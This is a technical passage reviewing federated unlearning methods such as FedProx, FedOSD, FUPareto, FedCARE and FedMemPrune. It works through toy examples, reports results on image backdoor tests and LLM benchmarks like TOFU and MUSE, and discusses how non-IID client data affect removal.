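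In this example, the right strength μ is always 5λ. Client B's gradient is zero at w = 1, so the pull toward the anchor, 0.2μ, has to cancel the push from the ascent term, λ. Calculating μ this way requires knowing how far the retrained model is from the anchor, which nobody knows in practice.

The curvature of the training loss also gives μ = 5. The summed loss of A and B is 2.5(w − 0.8)² + 0.4, which has curvature 5. With μ = 5, the proximal term therefore matches the original training loss up to a constant, and subtracting A's loss leaves B's. In principle, one could set μ by measuring this curvature, without retraining. But a large network's loss has different curvature in different directions, so no single μ can match them all.

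In the two-parameter example, the model starts at (1, 0.9), and unlearning should lower w₂ to 0 while leaving w₁ at 1. The proximal term limits the total change, but it penalizes the wanted change in w₂ and the unwanted change in w₁ equally. With μ = 1, and λ chosen so that w₂ ends at exactly 0, w₁ ends at 0.55. A weaker term does less harm because the retain loss then counts for more. With μ = 0.1, w₁ ends at 0.92.

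FedProx's own anchor moves to the new model after each round, so it would not limit even the total change. With λ = 1 and μ = 5, for example, the model goes from 0.8 to 1.000, 1.125 and 1.203 in successive rounds and eventually reaches 1.333, the same value it would reach with no proximal term.

### Anchoring to the remaining clients

The original model is a poor anchor because it still contains what it learned from the departing client. *Federated Unlearning: How to Efficiently Erase a Client in FL?* (Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues, 2022) uses a reference model that contains less of that client's contribution. Suppose client i leaves a group of N clients with equal amounts of data. The method has three steps.

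1. Client i computes the average of the other clients' latest models, w_ref = (Nw − w_i)/(N − 1), where w is the global model and w_i is the model that client i last sent. It can do this without seeing the other clients' models.
2. Starting from w_ref, it runs gradient ascent on its own data. If a step takes the parameters further than a distance δ from w_ref, the algorithm moves them back to the nearest point within that distance.
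3. The remaining clients run a few rounds of FedAvg from the result.

Unlike a proximal term, this constraint has no effect until the model reaches the limit, which it cannot cross. For a bowl-shaped loss such as A's, ascent always ends at the limit unless something stops it earlier, so δ largely determines how much the model forgets. Halimi and colleagues set δ to a third of the average distance between w_ref and ten random models. They also used an early-stopping threshold, chosen by trying a range of values.

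For clients A and B, the reference model leaves out more of A's influence when the clients take more local steps. With one local step of size 0.1, A last sent 0.72 and B last sent 0.88, so w_ref is 0.88. This is closer to 1 than the original model was, but B's last step began at 0.8, which A had helped to determine. With ten local steps, FedAvg settles at 0.604 and B's last model is at 0.998, so w_ref is almost identical to the retrained model. Client drift made the federated model worse, but it brings the reference model closer to the retrained one because B's local model reflects mostly B's own data.

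In either case, the final rounds of training on B's data would bring w to 1 from any starting point. The starting point matters more for a large network, because many of its parameter settings suit the remaining clients.

Halimi and colleagues tested the method on backdoors. In one setup, the departing client was one of five, and two-thirds of its images carried a small pixel pattern and a false label. The federated model learned to give that label to images with the pattern. On handwritten digits, after the ascent and one round of further training, the model classified 95.3 percent of clean images correctly and gave the false label to 11.38 percent of images with the pattern. Retraining took more than five rounds to do as well. To reach 98.13 percent accuracy on clean images, the clients sent 167 megabytes with this method and 453 with retraining.

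A backdoor is a favorable case because no other client needs the model to respond to the pattern. In a second test, the departing client had mirrored images instead. Halimi and colleagues left CIFAR-10 out of this test because a network retrained without the departing client still classified 71.14 percent of mirrored images correctly, about the same as for ordinary ones. Their main experiments compare the method only with retraining, so it is unclear how much the distance limit contributed.

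### Weighting the anchor by importance

Heng and Soh (2023), in *Selective Amnesia*, keep the original model as the anchor but use the importance weights of elastic weight consolidation, so that the penalty is strongest on the parameters that matter most to the model's output. They work with image generators, which produce a picture for a given class or description. Their starting point is an identity from probability theory. In terms of losses, it amounts to

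retain loss = loss on all the data − forget loss,

up to a constant. The importance-weighted penalty stands in for the loss on all the data. This is the same calculation that gave μ = 5 for clients A and B, where it recovers B's loss exactly without using B's data.

In Heng and Soh's early experiments on real models, the model gradually lost its ability to generate the classes it was supposed to keep. They therefore added replay, training on images of those classes that the original model had generated before unlearning began.

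Heng and Soh's second change was to replace the ascent term. When they used gradient ascent to make a model forget the digit 0, it kept generating zeros and got worse at the other digits. These models provide only a lower bound on the probability of an image, and lowering that bound does not necessarily lower the probability. Heng and Soh instead trained the model to generate something else for the forgotten class, such as random pixels, so that forgetting becomes an ordinary loss that gradient descent can reduce.

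The table shows the results of making a CIFAR-10 generator forget airplanes. FID measures how far the generated images of the other nine classes are from real ones, and lower is better. The last column gives the average probability of "airplane" that a separate classifier assigned to images generated for that class. This probability should fall to about 0.1 if the images contain no information about any of the ten classes.

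| Penalty strength | FID, other classes | Probability of "airplane" |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.67 | 0.979 |
| 1 | 19.3 | 0.700 |
| 10 | 9.08 | 0.156 |
| 50 | 8.41 | 0.142 |
| 100 | 8.33 | 0.235 |
| 10, without replay | 126 | 0.737 |

Raising the penalty strength from 50 to 100 left more of the airplane class in place, as expected from the example with A and B. Unexpectedly, the weakest penalty also left a lot of it in place. This may be because the classifier was trained on real photographs and tended to label badly degraded images as airplanes.

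Replay mattered much more than the penalty. Reducing the penalty's strength from 10 to 1 doubled the FID, while removing replay multiplied it by almost 14. Even a carefully weighted penalty was a poor substitute for examples of what the model should keep, although those examples could be artificial.

Heng and Soh also made Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, draw an ordinary middle-aged man when asked for Brad Pitt. In the resulting images where a celebrity detector found a face, the average probability it gave to Pitt fell from 0.61 to 0.08. The model's pictures of other celebrities with similar features also changed slightly. The weights can protect parameters that only the retained concepts use, but they cannot separate two concepts that use the same parameters.

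Importance weights also work badly with gradient ascent. In the example with two parameters, weights measured on the retain set would be 1 for w₁ and 0 for w₂. These weights protect the right parameter, but nothing stops w₂ from falling forever. A uniform penalty would stop it but would also disturb w₁. Replacing ascent with a target that the model can reach avoids this tradeoff.

### Moving away from the original model

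After unlearning, training on the remaining clients' data can restore what the model forgot. Some methods try to prevent this by keeping the model away from its original parameters. *Federated Unlearning with Gradient Descent and Conflict Mitigation* (2024) removes the part of each client's update that would move the model back toward them.

This rule's weakness is the opposite of a proximal term's. If unlearning took w from 0.8 to 1.2, B's update would point back toward 1, and so also toward 0.8. The rule would remove the whole update and leave the model at 1.2. A network with many parameters can still improve in other directions, but one cannot tell from distance to the original model whether an update is relearning the deleted data or repairing an overshoot.

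*Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026) proposes moving away from the original model without gradient ascent. It first trains the model to memorize the forget set better while keeping its predictions on the retained data stable. It then follows the line from this new model through the original and beyond. If the extra training took w from 0.8 to 0.7, going 0.2 past the original would give exactly 1. This method is more stable than ascent because all the training is descent, but someone still has to choose how far past the original to go.

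*FedCARE* (2026) restricts the direction of ascent instead of the distance. At each step, it removes the component of the update that would raise the loss on a set of reference data. This is another use of projection, so it again needs data that represent what the model should keep.

### FedProx in tests on language models

*OBLIVIONIS* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) has the largest set of results for FedProx in unlearning. The framework combines six federated algorithms with five unlearning methods, and its result tables cover four of those methods: gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, and SimNPO, a version of NPO that doesn't need a copy of the original model. A tenth of the 30 clients took part in each of ten rounds, training low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead of the full models. FedProx kept its usual moving anchor, with μ = 0.01.

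The table shows utility on TOFU, on a scale from 0 to 1, before and after removing 1 percent of the fictitious authors. The ranges cover the four unlearning methods.

| Model | FedAvg, before | FedAvg, after | FedProx, before | FedProx, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.43–0.44 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.59 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.58 | 0.47–0.49 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.64 | 0.57–0.58 | 0.60 | 0.37–0.46 |

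Zhang, Yan and colleagues also removed 5 and 10 percent of the authors. Across the three models, three forget sets and four unlearning methods, FedProx ended with lower utility than FedAvg in 33 of 36 comparisons, with one tie. It didn't improve forgetting much. On the 1B model with 1 percent removed, the study's forgetting score was between 0.61 and 0.65 with FedAvg and between 0.60 and 0.66 with FedProx. Retrained models scored 0.65 and 0.64.

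The moving anchor may be part of the reason. Once an unlearning step has damaged the global model, the damaged model becomes the next anchor, and the proximal term slows its repair. However, a μ of 0.01 exerts only a weak pull, which seems too small to explain the gap on the 8B model, where utility after gradient ascent was 0.57 with FedAvg and 0.37 with FedProx. The experiments appear to have used a single random seed, so chance could explain some of the difference.

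FedProx looks better on MUSE News, a test in which a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model must forget a set of news articles. Zhang, Yan and colleagues conclude that FedProx balances forgetting and utility better on this kind of task, but the scores before unlearning make that conclusion less convincing.

| Algorithm and stage | Verbatim recall (lower is better) | Recall of facts (lower is better) | Utility |
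|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, before unlearning | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| FedAvg, after gradient ascent | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| FedAvg, after SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| FedProx, before unlearning | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| FedProx, after gradient ascent | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| FedProx, after SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

Before unlearning, the FedProx model scored 0.09 higher on utility than the FedAvg model. With gradient ascent, it lost less utility but also forgot much less, which is the expected trade-off from a proximal term. With SimNPO, both models lost 0.10 of utility, and the FedProx model still retained more of the facts. FedProx may well be a good way to train the initial model, but these results give little reason to think it helps with unlearning.

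FedAvgM, another federated correction, did far worse. It adds momentum on the server, so that each update to the global model includes 90 percent of the previous one. If the clients' updates keep pointing in the same direction, the global updates grow to ten times their original size. On TOFU, with 1 percent of the authors removed, all four unlearning methods with FedAvgM reduced the 1B model's utility from 0.48 to less than 0.0002. In ordinary training, the gradients reverse once the model passes the minimum, which limits the momentum, but none of the four forgetting losses has such a minimum.

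### What SCAFFOLD would correct

Training separately on the parts of a summed loss can miss the sum's minimum. SCAFFOLD corrects this error in federated learning, but it can occur in unlearning too. Suppose one client holds the retaining loss, 2(w − 1)², and another holds the forgetting loss, −½w². Their sum is lowest at w = 1.333. But if both clients take ten local steps of size 0.1 before the server averages their results, FedAvg moves w from 0.8 to 1.54, 2.49 and 3.74 in three rounds, and w keeps growing after that.

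With the same local steps and freshly measured control variates, SCAFFOLD converges to 1.333. This is the minimum of the objective, but the objective is the wrong one because its minimum lies beyond the retrained model, so a better optimizer overshoots that model more reliably.

Zhong and colleagues tested several federated methods on unlearning in the same appendix where they argue that the two problems differ. They treated forgetting and retaining as the two clients and rewrote each method as a variant of DualOptim+. Each variant changes how DualOptim+ handles the shared base and the separate residuals over a cycle of one forgetting step and five retaining steps.

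- SCAFFOLD updates the residuals as DualOptim+ does, but it updates the base only once per cycle, by adding half the sum of the two residuals. A related method, MIME, becomes identical to SCAFFOLD when adapted this way.
- FedCM updates the base in the same way, but it keeps a running average of each loss's full gradient instead of a residual.
- Local Adam has no base. It keeps separate averages for the two losses, as DualOptim does, and replaces both with their mean at the end of each cycle.

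The test was to make Phi-1.5 unlearn 5 percent of TOFU's authors, using refusal targets. The forgetting column averages the study's two forgetting scores, and the overall score is the average of forgetting and utility.

| Method | Forgetting | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint updates | 65.4 | 36.3 | 50.85 |
| Alternating, shared average | 66.0 | 47.8 | 56.91 |
| DualOptim | 66.4 | 49.5 | 57.96 |
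| Adapted FedCM | 67.8 | 49.3 | 58.59 |
| Adapted SCAFFOLD | 67.1 | 50.4 | 58.76 |
| Adapted Local Adam | 68.2 | 49.7 | 58.93 |
| DualOptim+ | 67.6 | 51.5 | 59.57 |

All three adapted methods scored higher than DualOptim, which was designed for unlearning, and came within about a point of DualOptim+. That gap is uncertain, because DualOptim+ scored 61.30 in a separate set of runs with nominally the same settings. When Zhong and colleagues changed only when in each step DualOptim+ updates the base, its score fell to 58.14, below all three adapted methods. They suggest that DualOptim+ leads partly because it updates the base more often, but they did not test this separately.

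The adapted methods did not do badly at unlearning, but this is weak evidence against the ICML argument that unlearning and client drift are fundamentally different conflicts, because the methods had lost much of what made them federated. The original SCAFFOLD removes each client's own direction. If the adapted version moves the parameters along the base plus the residual, as DualOptim+ does, it adds each loss's own direction back. With steady gradients of −1 for forgetting and +1 for retaining, the original SCAFFOLD would not move the parameter, while the adapted version would follow each gradient in turn. The experiment is therefore better evidence about variations on DualOptim+ than about control variates.

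The adapted methods also benefit from alternating between the two losses, which accounts for about 6 of the 8.7 points between joint updates and DualOptim+. The methods' own rules add at most 2 more points. Zhong and colleagues did not include FedProx or any other method with an anchor, so their comparison does not show whether holding the model near a reference would have protected its utility.

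## Removing a client's data from a federated model

When a client leaves a federated system and wants its data removed, the model is at risk of both unlearning damage and client drift. Removal typically has three stages. First, the client stops contributing to training. An unlearning phase then raises the loss on its data, which often damages knowledge that the remaining clients share. Finally, the remaining clients train for more rounds to repair the damage, but this can bring back what unlearning removed.

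### Why removed knowledge comes back

The two-parameter example shows how this reversal happens. The remaining clients' loss is lowest when w₁ = 1, the departing client's loss is lowest when w₁ + w₂ = 2, and the model starts at (1, 0.9). Retraining would give (1, 0), where the departing client's loss is 0.5. Suppose gradient ascent takes the model to (0.4, 0.3). The departing client's loss is then 0.845, so the model seems to have forgotten too much. But recovery returns w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ at 0.3, and the loss falls to 0.245, about half the retrained value. Much of the apparent forgetting came from the change in w₁, which recovery reversed because the remaining clients' loss also depends on w₁.

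Accuracy on the departing client's data can rise after recovery even when unlearning has worked, because a model retrained without that client may also do well on data that resemble the other clients'. To distinguish this from failed unlearning, researchers often use a backdoor like the one in Halimi and colleagues' tests. No other client has the planted pattern, so if unlearning worked, the attack success rate (the share of marked images that receive the false label) should drop to almost zero and stay there.

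### FedOSD step by step

*Federated Unlearning with Gradient Descent and Conflict Mitigation* (Pan et al., AAAI 2025) introduced FedOSD, a method in which each unlearning round has three steps.

1. The server sends the current model to every client, including the departing one.
2. The remaining clients train as usual for one pass over their data. The departing client trains on a loss that falls as the model forgets.
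3. The server infers each client's gradient from how far its model moved, and uses these gradients to choose the direction of the update.

The departing client's loss is −ln(1 − p/2), where p is the probability of the correct label. It falls from 0.69 at p = 1 to zero at p = 0, so gradient descent can replace gradient ascent. A step of size η lowers the correct label's score by ηp(1 − p)/(2 − p), which is about 0.01η at p = 0.99, 0.17η at p = 0.5 and 0.005η at p = 0.01. The steps therefore shrink once the model has forgotten, whereas those of gradient ascent keep growing. The division by 2 keeps the early steps small. Without it, the loss would be −ln(1 − p) and the step at p = 0.99 would be 0.99η.

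The server then considers only directions at right angles to every remaining client's gradient and finds the one closest to the departing client's forgetting direction. Suppose two remaining clients have gradients (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and the forgetting direction is (2, −1, 2). Any direction at right angles to both gradients must have zeros in its first two coordinates, so the server gets (0, 0, 2) and scales it to the original length, (0, 0, 3). To first order, a step in this direction leaves each remaining client's loss unchanged, not just their average. With nine remaining clients, this constraint rules out at most nine independent directions in a network that has many thousands.

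On CIFAR-10, Pan and colleagues tried choosing an update direction that would improve both forgetting and retention. Accuracy for the remaining clients rose from 65.8 to 69.7 percent, but the attack still succeeded 33.1 percent of the time. The model had reached a point where no step could improve both.

During recovery, each remaining client applies the rule described earlier, which keeps its update from moving the model back toward the original parameters, and then rescales the update to its original length. In the two-parameter example, starting from (0.4, 0.3), this rule both raises w₁ and lowers w₂. With very small steps, the model ends at about (1, 0.05), close to the retrained model. But if unlearning had stopped at (0.4, 0), where w₂ was already correct, the rule would still lower w₂, to about −0.18.

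Pan and colleagues tested FedOSD on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two sets of small grayscale images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. Most tests had ten clients, one of which left. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for FedOSD and for Halimi and colleagues' distance-limited gradient ascent. Accuracy is the average for the remaining clients.

| Classes per client | Stage | Ascent: attack success | Ascent: accuracy | FedOSD: attack success | FedOSD: accuracy |
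|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Original model | 89.7% | 58.9% | 89.7% | 58.9% |
| 2 | After unlearning | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 54.9% |
| 2 | After recovery | 66.2% | 59.9% | 2.7% | 60.6% |
| 5 | Original model | 75.4% | 65.8% | 75.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 | After unlearning | 0% | 38.8% | 0% | 60.2% |
| 5 | After recovery | 60.2% | 65.8% | 1.6% | 65.9% |
| 10 (IID) | Original model | 24.3% | 73.1% | 24.3% | 73.1% |
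| 10 (IID) | After unlearning | 1.9% | 27.1% | 0% | 69.6% |
| 10 (IID) | After recovery | 14.4% | 73.7% | 3.0% | 73.4% |

Recovery restored most of the backdoor in every split after gradient ascent, but very little of it after FedOSD. Retraining reached only 58.3 percent accuracy with five classes per client, probably because it was limited to 200 rounds, compared with 2,000 for the original model.

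FedOSD's accuracy after unlearning depended on both its bounded loss and its update direction, which avoids gradient conflict with the remaining clients. The full method reached 60.2 percent. When Pan and colleagues kept the direction but replaced the loss with ordinary gradient ascent, accuracy fell to 22.4 percent. When they kept the bounded loss but followed the departing client's direction unchanged, accuracy was 39.1 percent. These results support the ICML paper's claim that opposed objectives cause damage, but steps that grow without limit did at least as much harm here.

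### What FUPareto and FedCARE change

FedOSD's loss reaches its minimum only when the correct label has zero probability, far below what a retrained model would give most images. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUPareto*, use a loss that stops much earlier,

max(0, z_correct − z_next − δ),

where z_correct is the correct label's score, z_next is the highest score of any other label, and δ is 0.001. If the scores are 5 for frog, 3 for cat and 1 for truck, the loss pushes the frog score down to about 3 and then vanishes. The model still gives frog a probability of about 47 percent. Wang and colleagues found that with FedOSD's loss, an attacker could more easily tell which images came from departing clients, because near-zero probabilities are themselves a recognizable trace. Their own loss still asks for a tie on every image, including ordinary ones that a retrained model would classify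 confidently.

FUPareto also alternates between two kinds of update. It begins with steps that lower every client's loss, trying a range of step sizes. When no size works, it takes a step at right angles to the remaining clients' gradients, as FedOSD does, and then returns to the first kind. This avoids the standstill that Pan and colleagues observed.

The main tests used 20 clients. When one client left, FUPareto and FedOSD both reduced attack success to 1 percent or less. The next table shows the results after recovery when five clients left at once.

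| Dataset | Measure | Original model | FedOSD | FUPareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Attack success | 84.0% | 4.4% | 1.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy | 85.4% | 85.7% | 88.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Attack success | 64.1% | 7.3% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | 39.5% | 43.7% | 46.0% |
| German traffic signs | Attack success | 43.3% | 4.7% | 1.4% |
| German traffic signs | Accuracy | 96.1% | 95.5% | 94.4% |

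FUPareto's recovery rule is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues want to keep the model from returning to its original parameters, but the formula as published would reduce the model's distance from them. The code may use the opposite sign. Whichever sign it uses, the backdoor hardly returned in these tests.

*FedCARE* has the departing client do the unlearning alone, whereas FedOSD needs all the other clients to take part. The departing client has no access to the others' data, so the server supplies a generator, a small network that makes artificial images of each class using only what the global model has learned. These images are the reference data for the projected gradient ascent described earlier. In recovery, the remaining clients train only the final layer, and the server removes any part of the averaged update that would move this layer back toward its original values.

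FedCARE reports tests with ten clients on handwritten digits, photographed house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each client's mix of classes was drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, whose setting α controls the skew. When α is close to zero, nearly all of a client's data belongs to one class, and when α is large, all clients have similar mixes. The main tests used α = 0.1, a strong skew.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the classes the departing client had held was 78.5 percent with FedCARE, 78.6 with retraining and 73.3 with FedOSD, so FedOSD forgot too much. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on those classes was about 3 points higher with FedOSD than with retraining. FedCARE took 125 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 487 for FedOSD and 7,892 for retraining.

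The protection during recovery greatly reduced attack success in a backdoor test on CIFAR-10. Ordinary FedAvg recovery left the attack success rate at 45.8 percent. Freezing the earlier layers reduced it to 20.7 percent, filtering the server's updates without freezing left it at roughly a third, and doing both reduced it to zero. Much of the backdoor evidently depended on the earlier layers, which the remaining clients would otherwise have restored along with the model's performance on their own data.

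### The most memorized examples

A backdoor is a single pattern that many images share, so a model can lose it and still remember individual images. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for traces of individual images.

1. Give each of the departing client's images a memorization score, as defined earlier, by comparing the original model with three models retrained without that client.
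2. Rank the images by this score. Put the top 20 percent into four groups of 5 percent each, and the rest into a fifth group.
3. Compare the unlearned model's accuracy in each group with the retrained model's.

The results below are for CIFAR-100 with ten clients and α = 0.5. FedRecovery uses stored updates to subtract the departing client's influence, and the Fisher-based method uses estimates of each parameter's importance to guide unlearning.

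| Method | Most memorized 5% | Least memorized 80% | All departing data | New test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 21.7% | 65.3% | 61.3% | 63.9% |
| FedOSD | 56.1% | 62.3% | 61.5% | 59.6% |
| FedRecovery | 42.9% | 61.7% | 60.9% | 48.0% |
| Fisher-based method | 43.3% | 64.1% | 61.7% | 58.0% |
| FedMemPrune | 27.3% | 63.4% | 60.4% | 63.0% |

FedOSD, FedRecovery and the Fisher-based method all come within half a point of the retrained model's accuracy on the departing client's data as a whole. But they correctly classify at least twice as many of the most memorized images as the retrained model does and slightly fewer of the ordinary ones, and these errors largely cancel in the average.

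The gap in the most memorized group is probably somewhat exaggerated. If Wei and colleagues used the same retrained models to choose the groups and to set the baseline, this group would contain images that those models happened to get wrong, and another retrained model might do better on them. This would not explain why FedOSD scored twice as high as FedMemPrune, though, because both were tested on the same images.

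FedMemPrune, Wei and colleagues' own method, finds the parameters with the smallest average gradients on the remaining clients' data, resets them to random values, and then trains the model on that data. The idea is that parameters those clients hardly use are likely to hold what the model memorized from the departing one. In this test it reset 85 percent of the parameters, so it comes fairly close to retraining but takes about half the time.

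### When fine-tuning is enough

Wei and colleagues also tried the simplest method, just letting the remaining clients continue training. They varied α on CIFAR-10, again with one of ten clients leaving.

| α | All departing data: fine-tuned | All departing data: retrained | Most memorized 5%: fine-tuned | Most memorized 5%: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 56.4% | 41.3% | 92.8% | 48.4% |
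| 1 | 97.7% | 74.2% | 100% | 15.1% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 77.8% | 100% | 7.0% |

When each client held a different class, fine-tuning removed everything the model had learned from the departed client, which Wei and colleagues attribute to catastrophic forgetting. Clients without a class lower the model's score for that class during training, and once the only client with truck data has left, no other client raises the truck score again. This forgetting fulfils the removal request, so a method that counteracts it, such as FedNTD, would probably interfere.

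The result at the most extreme skew deserves caution, because even the retrained model classified only 13.9 percent of test images correctly. That is barely better than chance with ten classes, so there was little knowledge to preserve. At α = 0.1, which is still a strong skew, fine-tuning left the model 15 points above retraining.

With more overlap, fine-tuning stops working because the remaining clients' data don't push the model to change. A model that has memorized a strange picture of a frog can keep it memorized while training on pictures of other frogs. The two-parameter example has the same problem, since the retain loss never moves w₂.

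### Instability and unfairness

Shao, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Federated Unlearning: a Perspective of Stability and Fairness* that the more the departing client's data differ from the rest, the harder it is to unlearn effectively while keeping the system stable. This contrasts with the extreme case, where non-IID data look helpful for removal. Their argument concerns continued training on the remaining clients. They measure effectiveness by how close the remaining clients' loss comes to its minimum, instability by the rise in loss over all the original clients, and unfairness by how unevenly the remaining clients' losses change.

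For clients A and B, moving w from 0.8 to 1 makes unlearning fully effective but raises the average loss over both clients from 0.2 to 0.25. That rise comes entirely from A, whose data the model is supposed to forget, so instability in this sense is partly what the request is meant to cause. If the server minimized the sum of Shao and colleagues' measures of ineffectiveness and instability, w would be 0.923 and the model would keep some of A's influence.

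Shao and colleagues also state lower limits on these trade-offs, but the limits do not hold as published. For A and B, the limit on the sum of ineffectiveness and instability is at least 0.98, but retraining gives 0.05. The fairness limit fails in an even simpler case, where three clients have the losses ½w², ½(w − ½)² and ½(w − 1)², and the middle one leaves. The best w is still ½, so no client's loss changes, but the formula gives a lower limit of 0.125.

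Removing a client with more unusual data usually reduces the model's performance more. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, ten clients each held four classes of handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 images. When three of them left, even retraining without their data reduced performance across the whole system.

Pan and colleagues' results give clearer evidence of unfairness. With five CIFAR-10 classes per client, accuracy across the remaining clients ranged from 62.9 to 68.3 percent before unlearning and from zero to 88.9 percent after distance-limited gradient ascent. Skewed data made the damage much more uneven, with a standard deviation across clients of 43 points, compared with about 1 point for IID data. With FedOSD, the range was 43.3 to 80.3 percent, and recovery narrowed it to 62.7 to 68.9 percent, so most of the unevenness in these tests was temporary.

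### Clients from different domains

In all these splits, the clients share one dataset and differ mainly in their labels. In *Federated Unlearning in the Wild*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead gave clients images from different sources. In a digit task, three clients had MNIST handwritten digits, three had photographed house numbers and three had digits from postal mail. In another task, five clients had CIFAR-10 images and five had larger photographs from ImageNet, and the two sources shared nine classes. One client then asked for a single class of its images to be removed, while all the other clients kept theirs.

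Huang and colleagues think it unfair to make clients retrain for someone else's request, so they had only the requesting client delete its data and retrain. That client's accuracy on the deleted class fell only slightly in the digit task, from 98.95 to 97.90 percent, and from 94.33 to 82.77 percent in the photograph task. Another method zeroed the neurons that responded most to the class. In the digit task, this reduced accuracy on the class to zero for all nine clients, although only one had requested deletion.

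Huang and colleagues count the small declines as failures to forget, but these declines may be close to what retraining without the client's data would produce. The other clients still had images of the class, and two of them (four in the photograph task) had images from the same source as the requesting client. A model retrained without one client's zeros would still recognize zeros. The method that reached 0% accuracy removed an ability that the other clients were entitled to keep.

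Deletion sometimes affected other clients too. In the photograph task, one client's accuracy on the class fell from 100 to 73.9 percent although it had not requested any deletion. This client's percentages are all multiples of 1/23, which suggests the drop involved only about six test images. In a larger task with 65 classes, a different client's accuracy rose from 33.3 to 66.7 percent, again probably on very few images.

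Huang and colleagues' method zeroes only neurons that matter much more to the requesting client than to the others. In the nine-class task, it reduced that client's accuracy on the class to 16.6 percent and mostly preserved accuracy on the other classes. But two other clients' accuracy on the class they had wanted to keep fell from 100 to 27.8 percent and from 94.1 to 20.5 percent. Even when clients' images of the same class look different, the network can use many of the same neurons for all of them.

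### Whether non-IID data make removal harder

These findings fit together because "non-IID" covers several situations. What matters for removal is how much the departing client contributed that nobody else has.

If the departing client was the only one with images of trucks, a model retrained without its data would not recognize trucks either. Fine-tuning can then achieve much of the removal, as Wei and colleagues found, but accuracy across the original classes falls, as Shao and colleagues describe. Removal is easier in this case but reduces the system's accuracy more, and no better algorithm can avoid that loss without keeping what the client asked to remove.

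If the other clients also have pictures of trucks, a model retrained without the departing client's data still recognizes most of that client's pictures. Average accuracy on them should hardly change, and a method that drives it to zero damages knowledge the other clients also contributed. The hard part is removing memorized details, because fine-tuning leaves them in place and average accuracy doesn't show them. The clients in Huang and colleagues' study fit this case even though their images come from different sources, because the class in question was never unique to one client.

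Real clients usually combine both situations, since some of their data is unusual and much of it resembles other clients' data. This mixture already appears at an α of 0.1, where fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the departing client's less memorized images to 52 percent but left it at 93 percent on the most memorized ones. A useful further test would be to remove all the clients from one source at once, such as the three with MNIST digits. The remaining clients would still cover the same classes, but none would have images that look like the deleted ones.
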